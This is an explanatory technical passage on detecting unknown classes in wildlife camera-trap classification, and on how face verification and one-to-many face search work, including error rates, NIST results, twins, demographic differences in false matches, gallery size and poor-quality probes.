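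For CLIP, the raw similarity worked worse than the top probability, with an AUROC of 72.2% against 79.7%. The entropy of the probabilities did slightly better than both, at 80.2%. A likely reason for the raw similarity's weaker result is that some pictures have fairly high similarities with every phrase and others have low ones. The okapi photograph scored 0.28 with its own name and only 0.26 with "zebra", but a similarity of 0.26 means little until the program compares it with the rest of the list.

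Maximum concept matching, from *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), keeps that comparison but replaces the scale of 100 in CLIP's softmax with 1/τ, where τ is a temperature that the user chooses. The score is the highest probability that results. At τ = 0.01 this is CLIP's ordinary top probability, which depends mostly on the lead over the closest rivals. At a large τ, it depends on the lead over the average of all the names. Here are two made-up photographs and a list of 40 names:

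| Photograph | Top similarity | Other similarities | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bongo (listed) | "bongo", 0.30 | "sitatunga", 0.295; 38 names at 0.18 | 62% | 2.80% |
| Motorbike (not listed) | "forest elephant", 0.23 | 39 names at 0.18 | 79% | 2.62% |

The sitatunga is an antelope that resembles the bongo, so "bongo" scores only slightly higher than "sitatunga" on the bongo photograph. At the low temperature, any threshold that accepts the bongo also accepts the motorbike. At τ = 1, the bongo correctly scores higher than the motorbike, although the scores are useless as percentages. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the best temperature depends on the dataset. No temperature helps much with an unlisted okapi, because "zebra" fits that photograph clearly better than the other names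 do.

### Distance from the examples

Prototype classifiers have the same weakness if they turn distances into probabilities. In the earlier two-number example, the okapi's prototype was at (4, 3) and the bongo's at (2, 5). A picture at (30, 20) is far from both, with squared distances of 965 and 1,009. But the softmax uses only the difference of 44, so it gives the okapi a probability of practically 100%. The program should therefore check the smallest distance and answer "unknown" if it is above, say, 9.

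OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016 and which Chen and colleagues call the first open-set method based on deep learning, builds distance into the classifier:

1. Average the scores that the network gives to correctly classified training pictures of each class.
2. Record how far the most distant of those pictures lie from the average, and fit a curve to these distances.
3. For a new picture, reduce the scores of the top classes according to how extreme its distance is on each class's curve.
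4. Give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown", and apply the softmax to all of them.

Suppose a picture scores 8 for "bongo" but lies so far from typical bongos that the program moves three quarters of that score to "unknown". "Bongo" then has 2 and "unknown" has 6, which gives "unknown" a probability of 98% if the other scores are negligible.

Simpler scores have often done better than this approach. Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods on moths. For unknown moths from the area around north-eastern North America, OpenMax had an AUROC of 70.0%, while the plain top probability had 86.7%. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) compared the highest score before the softmax with the distance to the nearest training picture. On unknown birds from the same genus as a known one, the highest score reached 70.1% and the distance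 64.1%.

Distance can still add information. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sum −log p + γ(1 − cos(v, m)), where p is the top probability, v is the image's embedding, m is the average embedding of the predicted class and γ sets the weight of the second term. A high sum suggests that the image belongs to none of the listed classes. The motorbike may have a high p, but its embedding is unlikely to also be very similar to the average elephant embedding.

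### Adding names to catch the unknowns

Another approach is to add names that nobody wants as answers, and to reject a picture whenever one of them wins. Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl". These are the results for ImageBind, one of their six models:

| Added strings | Unknown pictures given a listed name | Accuracy on known pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50,000 | 76.8% |
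| 500 | 29,172 | 71.7% |
| 2,500 | 22,872 | 68.4% |

The strings rejected more than half of the unknown images, but also about 4,200 images that the model had previously labelled correctly. Each added string is another chance to outscore the right answer. If each of 2,500 strings had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a correct answer would be lost 22% of the time. Real strings overlap, so both the losses and the benefits level off. The first 500 strings removed about 4,100 errors for each point of accuracy lost, and the next 2,000 removed about 1,900 per point.

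CLIP gained less. With 2,500 strings, it still gave 35,092 unknown images a listed name, and its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. For some models, the strings mainly caught low-confidence errors, which a threshold could also have rejected.

Adding a large number of real words to the list doesn't work either, though they seem a better choice than made-up ones like "braxl". When Miller and colleagues added real classes related to those in ImageNet, the models became worse at both naming images from known classes and rejecting images from unknown ones.

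Later methods usually rank the words in a large lexicon by their similarity to the listed names and add the least similar. *NegRefine* (2025) identifies two kinds of word that cause trouble in this selection. Names of people and places take up much of it. Subcategories of the listed classes are worse, because CLIP tends to rate an image as more similar to a specific name than to a general one. If the survey's list says only "monkey" and the added words include "colobus", the program will probably reject the survey's colobus photographs. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that rules of thumb let in words that aren't true negatives, and proposes a correction for the resulting bias.

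The added words also have to resemble the unknown classes that appear in the images. In *object detection*, where a model locates objects as well as naming them, *NegAS* (2026) found that its added words had an average similarity of 0.65 with the unknown classes in one dataset but only 0.40 in another. Adding random noise to the words' embeddings, so that they covered more of the embedding space, helped in the second dataset and did little in the first. The survey team could add the names of the region's other mammals, along with "a person", "a motorbike" and "an empty forest". Images of the chevrotain would then match its name and be rejected, but the team can't add the name of a species that zoologists haven't described.

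### "None of these" as an answer

A multimodal language model can choose "none of these" like any other answer, so the team doesn't have to set a threshold. But the team has less control over how often the model rejects a picture.

*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on photographs of 100 well-documented insect species and 100 rare ones, many of which may be new to science. Each model was prompted to name the order, family, genus and species, and to answer "Unknown" wherever it was unsure.

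| Model | Named a species on well-documented insects | Correctly answered "Unknown" on rare insects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus has the best result on rare insects, 87.8%, because it never named a species. Two other models that almost never named one got the same score. A program that always answered "Unknown" would probably get it too, since a few of the rare insects do have a species label. GPT-4.1 named species more often, but the first column counts any species name, right or wrong, and its species F1 on these insects was 0. It got the order right every time, and its F1 was 44% for family and 8% for genus. A program that answers "some kind of antelope" when it can't name the species would therefore preserve information that "unknown" discards.

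Newer models also need firm instructions to abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested abstention on illustrated exam questions, 253 of which had no valid answer. With a standard instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1.2% of those and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. A much stronger instruction raised these rates to 41.7% and 37.2%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1 point for Claude and 6.5 points for GPT-5. Answering exam questions is a different task from naming animals, but a team should still test several wordings of the instruction.

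Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trained a small classifier on the scores a model gives to the first word of its answer, and used it to replace suspect answers with "none of the above". When the threshold was chosen on separate images to avoid losing correct answers, correct abstention rose by 7.3 points and the model kept all 57 answers it had gained from earlier tuning. At its default threshold, the classifier replaced 298 correct answers.

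### Near and far unknowns

A chevrotain is a near unknown for the survey because it resembles animals on the list, while a motorbike is a far unknown. Whether an unknown is near or far can matter more than the choice of method.

*DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the 16 species most similar to a picture in a collection of 10,000, shows a multimodal language model four pictures of each, and lets the model pick one or answer "discovery". The table compares the share of unknown pictures that the program flagged with the share flagged by a threshold on the top probability, which Wang and colleagues set to lose at most 5% of the accuracy.

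| Unknown pictures | Threshold | DeepTaxon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Butterflies | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Dogs | 33.1% | 42.9% |
| Flowers | 26.2% | 49.4% |
| Food | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| Cars | 77.0% | 99.8% |
| Aircraft | 92.9% | 99.9% |

The program misses five out of six unknown butterflies, although its results on cars and aircraft alone would suggest that it had solved the problem. The name "discovery" is also slightly misleading, because the model was trained to give that answer whenever the right species wasn't among the 16, even if it was a known species that the search had missed.

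Lang and colleagues used the family tree of species to measure how an unknown species' distance from the known ones affects detection. They trained networks from scratch on 745 bird species, so that the networks could not have seen the unknown birds in pre-training. For unknown species from the same genus as a known one, a single network had an AUROC of 68.0% on birds and 75.3% on insects. Detection was generally easier for more distant relatives. They call the difficulty of detecting close relatives the "familiarity trap". A model can recognise an okapi from what it learned about other animals because they look alike, but this resemblance also makes an okapi hard to reject when it is not a listed class.

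The moth benchmark by Chen and colleagues has unknowns at three distances from the known classes: moths from just outside each region, moths from Australia, and other insects and spiders. For north-eastern North America, scoring images by their top probability gave AUROCs of 86.7%, 93.6% and 94.3% respectively. An earlier insect study, *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification* (2023), included human faces among its far unknowns. Faces are a fair test if people walk past the camera, but the results are little evidence of how well a classifier rejects new insects.

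Training on additional lookalike species helps a network reject unknown ones. Chen and colleagues provide pictures of thousands of extra moth species, neither known classes nor test unknowns, for which a network can be trained to give low-confidence predictions. In the Central America test, one such method scored 90.1% on nearby moths with these pictures and 85.3% with everyday objects instead. Everyday objects worked better on insects other than moths (93.9% against 91.3%), so the extra pictures should resemble the unknowns that matter most.

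Tan and colleagues go further and give each known species a second score, which the network learns to raise for the extra species most similar to that species. A picture that looks more like a bongo than like anything else on the list can then still be rejected if the bongo's second score is high enough. With the second scores, the AUROC on nearby Central American moths was 95.6%, against 92.9% for a network trained without the extra species. Training the network only to be less confident on the extra species gave 94.9%.

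### Finding a new species

Chen and colleagues also collected 197 pictures of 133 unknown moth species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. DNA suggests that 59 of the species are new to science. Methods that did well on the main benchmark tended to do well on these pictures too, so ordinary unlisted species seem a reasonable substitute for undescribed ones.

On these island moths, the method by Tan and colleagues had an AUROC of 96.1% but an AUPR of only 38.8%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged pictures that are really unknown, averaged over thresholds. It is low because unknowns are rare. They make up only about 1% of the pictures if the comparison set was the benchmark's 18,163 test pictures of known Central American moths. The paper also gives a false positive rate of 16.1%, apparently with unknowns as the positive class. Catching 187 of the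 197 unknowns would then mean flagging about 2,900 known moths, so a taxonomist would find one unknown in every 16 or 17 flagged pictures. That is still far better than searching all 18,000, but the flags should not be counted as discoveries.

The benchmark pictures were also sharper than most camera-trap pictures, so the survey team needs its own test. It can follow Miller and colleagues by removing one familiar species at a time from the list and running the program on photographs of that species. It should also leave the species out of any tuning data or stored examples. Removing "bongo" while "sitatunga" stays on the list creates a near unknown, and the team should report such cases separately from easy ones like the elephant.

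The team can then set the threshold according to how many photographs people can check. If the rangers can check 5,000 of the 100,000 photographs, the team sets the threshold so that the program rejects about 5,000, and asks the rangers to check a few hundred accepted ones too. If they find chevrotains among the rejected photographs, the team can add the name to the list, but it should then rerun the program on all the photographs, because the program has probably already labelled other chevrotains as antelopes.

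## Compare two faces when one photograph is on file

For a passport gate, every traveller is a new class, like the okapi in the survey. The passport holds one photograph, and the gate's network almost certainly never trained on pictures of that person. The gate decides whether the stored photograph and a new picture from its camera show the same person, rather than choosing a name from a list. This check is called one-to-one comparison, or verification.

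*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the usual steps. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms from companies and universities on photographs it keeps secret.

1. Detection finds the face in each picture.
2. Alignment turns and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in about the same place.
3. A network turns the aligned face into an embedding, which the industry calls a template.
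4. The program compares the two embeddings and gets a similarity score.
5. If the score reaches the match threshold, the program reports the two faces as the same person.

In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) describe a widely used way to train the network in step 3. They align each face by five points, crop it to 112 by 112 pixels and reduce it to an embedding of 512 numbers. They train the network to identify the person in each picture. Their main training set has 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, and the network's last layer holds one vector for each of these people, which serves as that person's centre. After training, they discard this layer and keep the part that produces embeddings. They remove anyone who appears in both the training and the test data, so everyone in the tests is an unseen class.

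### A margin between people

For a picture of person y, the ArcFace loss is

loss = −log( exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ) ) )

where θ_y is the angle between the picture's embedding and the centre of the right person, θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another person j, and the sum runs over all the other people. Deng and colleagues set the scale s to 64. Without m, this would be an ordinary softmax on cosine similarities, like CLIP's. The margin m, set to 0.5 radians or about 28.6 degrees, makes the picture count as further from the right centre than it is.

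Suppose embeddings are two-dimensional, with Anna's centre at 0° and Bea's at 60°. A picture of Anna lies at 25° and a picture of Bea at 35°. Without the margin, the softmax gives Anna's picture a 99.6% probability of being Anna, so training would barely move it. But it is only 10° from the picture of Bea, while another picture of Anna could lie at −25°, 50° away. The network classifies all three pictures correctly, but any angle threshold loose enough to match the two pictures of Anna would also match the first one with the picture of Bea.

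With the margin, the loss is computed as if Anna's picture were 53.6° from her centre. The probability of "Anna" drops to less than one in a million, and training moves the picture towards her centre until it lies within about 15.7°. If the same happens to Bea's pictures, the nearest pictures of the two women are at least 28.6° apart, which is the margin.

The gap matters because the network has no centre for a person it was not trained on. The gate can only compare two embeddings by the angle between them, so pictures of one person must lie close together and pictures of different people far apart. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) credits these compact, well-separated classes with helping ArcFace generalise to people it was not trained on. What the network learns from thousands of faces carries over to new ones, as what a model learns from leopards carries over to okapis, though probably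 less well for kinds of face that were scarce in training.

A version of ArcFace trained on about 10,000 people correctly judged 99.5% of pairs in a standard test of unseen people. It was 95.6% accurate on a test with large differences in pose and 95.2% accurate on one with large age gaps. Training with margins between 0.4 and 0.55 gave nearly the same results.

### Two error rates and one threshold

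An accuracy of 99.5% means one mistake in 200 pairs, and a bank would want to know whether that mistake locks out a customer or lets in a thief. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall below it.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for different people and 0.6 for the same person, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases.

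| Match threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 makes false matches about 110 times rarer, but it also rejects almost one in six of the right people. Only a better algorithm or better photographs can lower both error rates. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. A border gate with an officer beside it can tolerate more false non-matches than a phone, because the officer can check the passport by eye.

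### What a "93% match" means

A score measures similarity on a scale that the developer chose. Grother gives results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The third column is the share of comparisons between different people that would score at least as high.

| Algorithm | Score | Different people scoring as high | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
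| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Fewer than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | Almost 1 in 2 | Failed match |

NEC's score of 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.4118 but is much weaker evidence of a match. A developer could rescale any of these scores to 0–100 and show the user "93%", but nobody can tell whether that is strong evidence without the false match rate at that score. Lennon is also a slightly easy test, since the training data of recent algorithms may well include him.

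The probability that a match is wrong differs from the false match rate because it also depends on how likely the two pictures were to show the same person before they were compared. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1%. At a border where one traveller in 1,000 carries someone else's passport, 10 million travellers include 10,000 impostors. The system accepts about one impostor and about 9.9 million honest travellers, so almost every match is right. If the same system compares a photograph of a stranger with one of a man who has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that stranger, a match has about a 50% chance of being right.

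The border example is too optimistic because it assumes that impostors carry random passports. A sensible impostor would pick the passport of someone who looks like him.

### What one photograph leaves out

The five okapi photographs gave the survey team a rough idea of how much okapi pictures vary. A single passport photograph can't do this for its holder, because it shows her at one age, from one angle and in one light. It doesn't show what she looks like with heavy make-up or after a broken nose.

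The reasoning in the section on few-shot methods implies that the squared distance from a new picture of a person to one stored picture is, on average, twice the squared distance to the person's true centre. Using the average of five stored pictures reduces that ratio to 1.2. Deng and colleagues use such averages when a test supplies several pictures or video frames of someone. A passport office could do the same with old passport photographs, though a picture taken twenty years ago may move the average in the wrong direction.

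The same threshold also applies to people whose pictures vary by different amounts. Suppose new pictures of Carl score 0.70 on average against his stored photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while Dana's average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.12, because she often changes her hair and glasses. At a threshold of 0.4, the gate almost never rejects Carl but rejects Dana about one time in five. Lowering the threshold only for Dana would help her, but one stored photograph isn't enough to determine that she needs it. The lower threshold would also let more strangers pass as her.

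Children are a large group with this problem, because their faces change quickly. Grother reports that a Clearview AI algorithm, searching 1.6 million stored faces, missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It did best on people who were between 30 and 60 in their stored photograph. These error rates are for searches rather than one-to-one comparisons, but the ageing that causes the errors affects both.

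Grother says face recognition should work as expected when the head is turned or nodded by no more than 5 degrees and tilted by no more than 8. Many algorithms can handle larger angles, but he shows that both error rates rise as the face turns away from the camera. He also shows that very small pictures can produce high scores for different people, so the system should reject a picture of 32 by 24 pixels before it computes an embedding.

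### Twins and lookalikes

NIST tested the hardest lookalikes directly. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, used 5,938 pictures of 698 pairs of twins, most of the pairs photographed at festivals for twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary police photographs (mugshots) of people of the same sex. These are the results for five of the most accurate algorithms at the time:

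| Pairs compared | False match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

No algorithm in the test could tell identical twins apart. The few that seemed to also failed to match two pictures of the same twin, so they were just inaccurate. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because photos of identical twins score about as high as two mugshots of one person. A threshold that rejected the twin would also reject the passport's owner. Algorithms that did better on mugshots were no better at telling same-sex twins apart.

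Hanaoka and colleagues excluded many pictures because some of the twin records contained errors, but labelling mistakes can't explain rates this high. The researchers suggest using skin texture and pores, which a method in a 2004 patent had already used to tell twins apart. Many networks discard this detail by shrinking the picture first. A face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, as in ArcFace, has no visible pores.

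About 3% of babies born in the United States in 2020 were twins or other multiples, so the problem isn't rare. Other siblings can cause it too, and Apple warns that Face ID is less reliable for siblings who look like the owner and for children under 13. Some unrelated people also look alike by chance. At a false match rate of one in a million, a city of eight million people contains about eight strangers who would match a given photograph, and more if the face is a common type.

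### NIST's one-to-one results

NIST reports the false non-match rate at a fixed, low false match rate, which makes algorithms with different score scales comparable. In the 2022 twins report, the leading algorithms failed to match 0.21% of mugshot pairs of the same person at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition software, publishes summaries of more recent NIST results. Its undated page covers mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The best competing algorithm missed 0.19% of true pairs, Neurotechnology's own missed 0.23% and the median algorithm missed 0.61%. The best result is about the same as in 2022, although the pictures are further apart in time and the false match rate is ten times stricter. An older Neurotechnology page gives 0.06% for the best competing algorithm on good visa photographs, at a false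 match rate of one in a million. Neurotechnology has an interest in how it presents these figures, although they show rivals beating its own product.

The gap between the best and median algorithms matters to a buyer. On those older mugshots, the median algorithm wrongly rejected about three times as many genuine matches as the best one.

Results on good pictures don't directly predict results on poor ones. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that in NIST's March 2026 update, a new algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots but ranked 14th when visa photographs were compared with border pictures in which the head was turned by 45 degrees or more. Grother lists very poor quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main causes of the remaining errors in 2026. A buyer should therefore look at the test whose pictures are closest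 to those the system will get, because mugshot results are of very little use for judging a system whose camera hangs above a doorway.

### Who gets the false matches

All these rates are averages. In December 2019, NIST reported that the accuracy of most of the algorithms differed between demographic groups. Grother reports that false match rates were higher for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, NIST set each algorithm's threshold on white men, for example at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and then applied the same threshold to the other groups.

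*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (Security Industry Association, 2020) cites one algorithm from the NIST report that had a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, which was 10 times and 2.5 times the rate for white men. The association, which represents the industry, points out that all these rates are low in absolute terms. It adds that only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

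That is a fair point about a single comparison, but a million comparisons between different people would still give this algorithm about 1,000 false matches for Black women and 100 for white men. The rates also look worse in smaller groups. In June 2026, Grother showed results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, with one threshold for everyone, set for an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000:

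| Group | False match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The last rate, 1.4%, is not low, and it is about 220 times the first. These rates are for comparisons within a group, such as one Nigerian woman over 65 with another. Pairs from different parts of the world are much easier to tell apart, and for many of them the rate was around one in a million. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of the relevant risk at a border, where the person using a Kenyan woman's stolen passport will most likely be another woman who looks Kenyan.

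Other algorithms do better or worse than this one, but Grother reports that false match rates still differ between groups for most of the algorithms submitted to NIST's current tests. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, ranks algorithms by these differences across 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It gives the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's, and the ratio of the worst to the average. The second ratio is useful because the first can become very large when the best group has almost no false matches.

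### Proposed causes

NIST explains false non-matches and false matches differently. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting can correct much of this.

Some groups have more false matches than others even when the photographs are excellent. NIST explains that the algorithm generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another, and that this can happen when the training data contain too few people from the higher-scoring group. The ArcFace loss suggests how this happens. If a training set includes only a handful of elderly Nigerian women, the network rarely has to separate two of them during training and may never learn the features that distinguish them.

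Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. This fits the explanation, since their developers probably trained on many Chinese faces, but the evidence is indirect because these developers may differ from others in more than their data. A direct test would train the same network on sets that differ only in the share of each group. Apple notes that children's features may not have fully developed, so too little data may not be the whole explanation for them.

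### What happens to the gap as algorithms improve

A lower average error doesn't necessarily bring the groups' error rates closer together. Suppose group A's similarity scores for pairs of different people follow the earlier bell curve, and group B's follow the same curve shifted up by 0.1, so the algorithm rates members of group B as slightly more alike.

| Match threshold | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
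| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 |

A stricter threshold lowers both rates, but the ratio between them grows because the far end of a bell curve falls off faster and faster. A better algorithm can have the same effect. If it narrows both curves from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.08 but leaves the shift unchanged, group B's rate at a threshold of 0.4 falls from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 11,000. Group A's falls from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 3.5 million, so the ratio rises from 43 to about 310. The ratio shrinks only if the new algorithm also reduces the shift.

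Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but the warning also applies to NIST's rankings. NIST sets every algorithm to the same overall false match rate and ranks those with fewer false non-matches as more accurate, so the rankings don't measure how false matches are spread across groups. Grother asks whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, and gives the example of a December 2020 algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk. At an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000, its rate for the worst group he shows was about 1 in 150.

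Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups, to watch for such differences once the system is running, and to raise the threshold where false matches are too common. But in the example above, giving group B the protection group A has at a threshold of 0.4 means raising the threshold to 0.5 for everyone, and the gate would then turn away 16% of the people it should admit instead of 2.3%.

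## Search a gallery for one face

A passport gate compares a traveller with one stored photograph. A detective with a picture of an unknown shoplifter doesn't know which stored photograph to compare it with, so she searches the whole gallery, which may hold millions of police mugshots. In this one-to-many search, or identification, the program compares the embedding of her picture, called the probe, with the embedding of every image in the gallery. It returns a ranked list of candidates, usually leaving out those that score below the match threshold.

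A gallery image of the same person as the probe is a mate. The search is mate-present if the gallery contains one and mate-absent if it doesn't, and the detective usually can't tell which kind she is running. Each kind has its own error:

- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of mate-absent searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of mate-present searches that fail to return the mate.

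A program with no threshold has an FPIR of 100%, because it always returns the closest image as a match. If the shoplifter has never been arrested, every candidate on the list is innocent of the theft.

### One in a million, a million times

If f is the false match rate of a single comparison and N is the number of stored images, a mate-absent search produces N · f false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

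FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−N·f)

If the false match rate is one in a million and the gallery holds a million images, a search produces one false match on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

| Stored images | Average false matches | Chance of at least one | Typical score of the best lookalike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.43 |
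| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.48 |
| 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% | 0.54 |

The gallery in the last row is about the size of the UK's Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test described later. Keeping the FPIR at 1% in a gallery that large would require a false match rate of about one in 1.9 billion.

The comparisons in a search aren't independent, because they all use the same probe. Suppose one probe in ten shows a very common type of face and matches ten strangers on average, while the other nine match nobody. The average is still one false match per search, but only about 10% of searches have any. Stored images of the same person also tend to match or fail together. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs of only about 116,000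 people.

The false match rate is also higher between people in the same demographic group, so searching for a young man in a gallery of young men will produce more false matches than you would expect from a rate measured on random pairs.

Still, the formula is a good guide to the effect of gallery size when false matches are rare. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives results for a system that checks people walking past a camera against a watchlist. Its FPIR was 0.017% with 18,000 stored images and 0.002% with 1,800. The article also gives these rates as 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 57,000. The first is exactly ten times the second, so the laboratory may have calculated one from the other.

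### Why the best stranger gets closer

Each extra image is another chance to find someone who happens to look like the person in the probe. The last column of the table uses the previous section's bell curve for the scores of different people. The highest-scoring stranger typically gets 0.32 in a gallery of 1,000 and 0.54 in a gallery of 19 million.

On the matching curve for two pictures of one person, where the average is 0.6, a true mate would score below 0.32 only about once in 400 searches, but below 0.54 in 27% of them. So a larger gallery is more likely to include the shoplifter, but it also contains a stranger who may outrank her. (The next section covers what such close lookalikes do to witnesses.)

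### When the probe is a bad picture

Leading systems are close to perfect on good photographs in NIST's one-to-many tests, which have used galleries of about 26 million images. But probe images from surveillance cameras are often poor, and *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems can have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) above 20% when the probe or the stored images are poor.

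Pangelinan and colleagues measured how image quality affects a search's ability to determine whether a person is in the gallery. They used mugshots of 12,926 Black men from the MORPH research collection. For 2,123 of the men, they used the most recent picture as the probe and older ones as mates. They ran each probe with its mates in the gallery and again without them.

They built nine galleries. Four contained all the men, with one to four images of each, and five contained between 2,500 and 12,500 men, with two images of each. Each probe came in four versions: the original, a blurred one, one reduced to 18 by 18 pixels, with the eyes about six pixels apart, and one reduced to 14 by 14, with the eyes about five pixels apart. Testing each version against each gallery gave 36 conditions.

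Systems usually decide whether the person is in the gallery by applying a threshold to the top score. Pangelinan and colleagues set theirs at 0.495, where both kinds of error were equally common with good probes and two stored images per man. They kept that threshold in all 36 conditions, as a police force would have to if it couldn't recalibrate for every picture. For comparison, they computed the threshold that balances the two errors in each condition. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing which probes have mates.

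### Ask ten matchers

Their alternative runs the search with ten matchers, which are separately trained face recognition networks, and compares their top-ranked people instead of using the score. If all ten rank the same person first, the program reports that the person being searched for is in the gallery. Otherwise it reports that the search is mate-absent.

A true mate should come first in every network, since the two pictures show the same face. A stranger often comes first because of something incidental, and another network may rank a different stranger first. With good probes and one stored image per man, the ten matchers together produced an average of 1.0 different top-ranked people per search when the mate was in the gallery and 4.3 when he was not.

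The table shows the results with two stored images of each of the 12,926 men. The first number in each cell is the mate-present recall, the share of mate-present searches that the method classified as mate-present. The second is the mate-absent recall, the share of mate-absent searches that it rejected.

| Probe | Fixed threshold | Threshold reset for each condition | Agreement of ten matchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
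| Original | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 93.9% |
| Blurred | 33.0% / 100% | 91.1% / 91.0% | 86.3% / 97.3% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 100% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 84.2% / 96.7% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 100% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 33.0% / 98.4% |

The fixed threshold was excellent on good pictures, but it rejected two thirds of the mate-present searches with moderately degraded probes and over 99% of those with the worst probes. Poor quality lowers the scores of true mates, so a threshold that suits good pictures is far too high for bad ones. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across the 36 conditions, mostly because probe quality varied.

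Agreement worked about as well overall as the threshold that nobody could set in practice. In every condition with degraded probes, its average of the two recalls was within 1.3 points of the threshold's. However, it missed more true mates and accepted fewer strangers.

When the method accepted a mate-present search, the agreed person was the right one 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the reset threshold on the worst probes. These figures leave out searches with no mate, so the share of all accepted matches that are right can be lower. Suppose 1,000 good probes include only 100 of people who are in the gallery. By the figures in the table, agreement would accept all 100 and about 55 of the other 900, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. The fixed threshold would accept only about two of the 900, which makes it clearly better for good pictures.

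With the same mix of people but probes of 14 by 14 pixels, agreement would find 33 of the 100 and accept about 14 strangers. The reset threshold would accept 64 of the 100, some under the wrong name, and about 314 strangers.

### When all the matchers are wrong together

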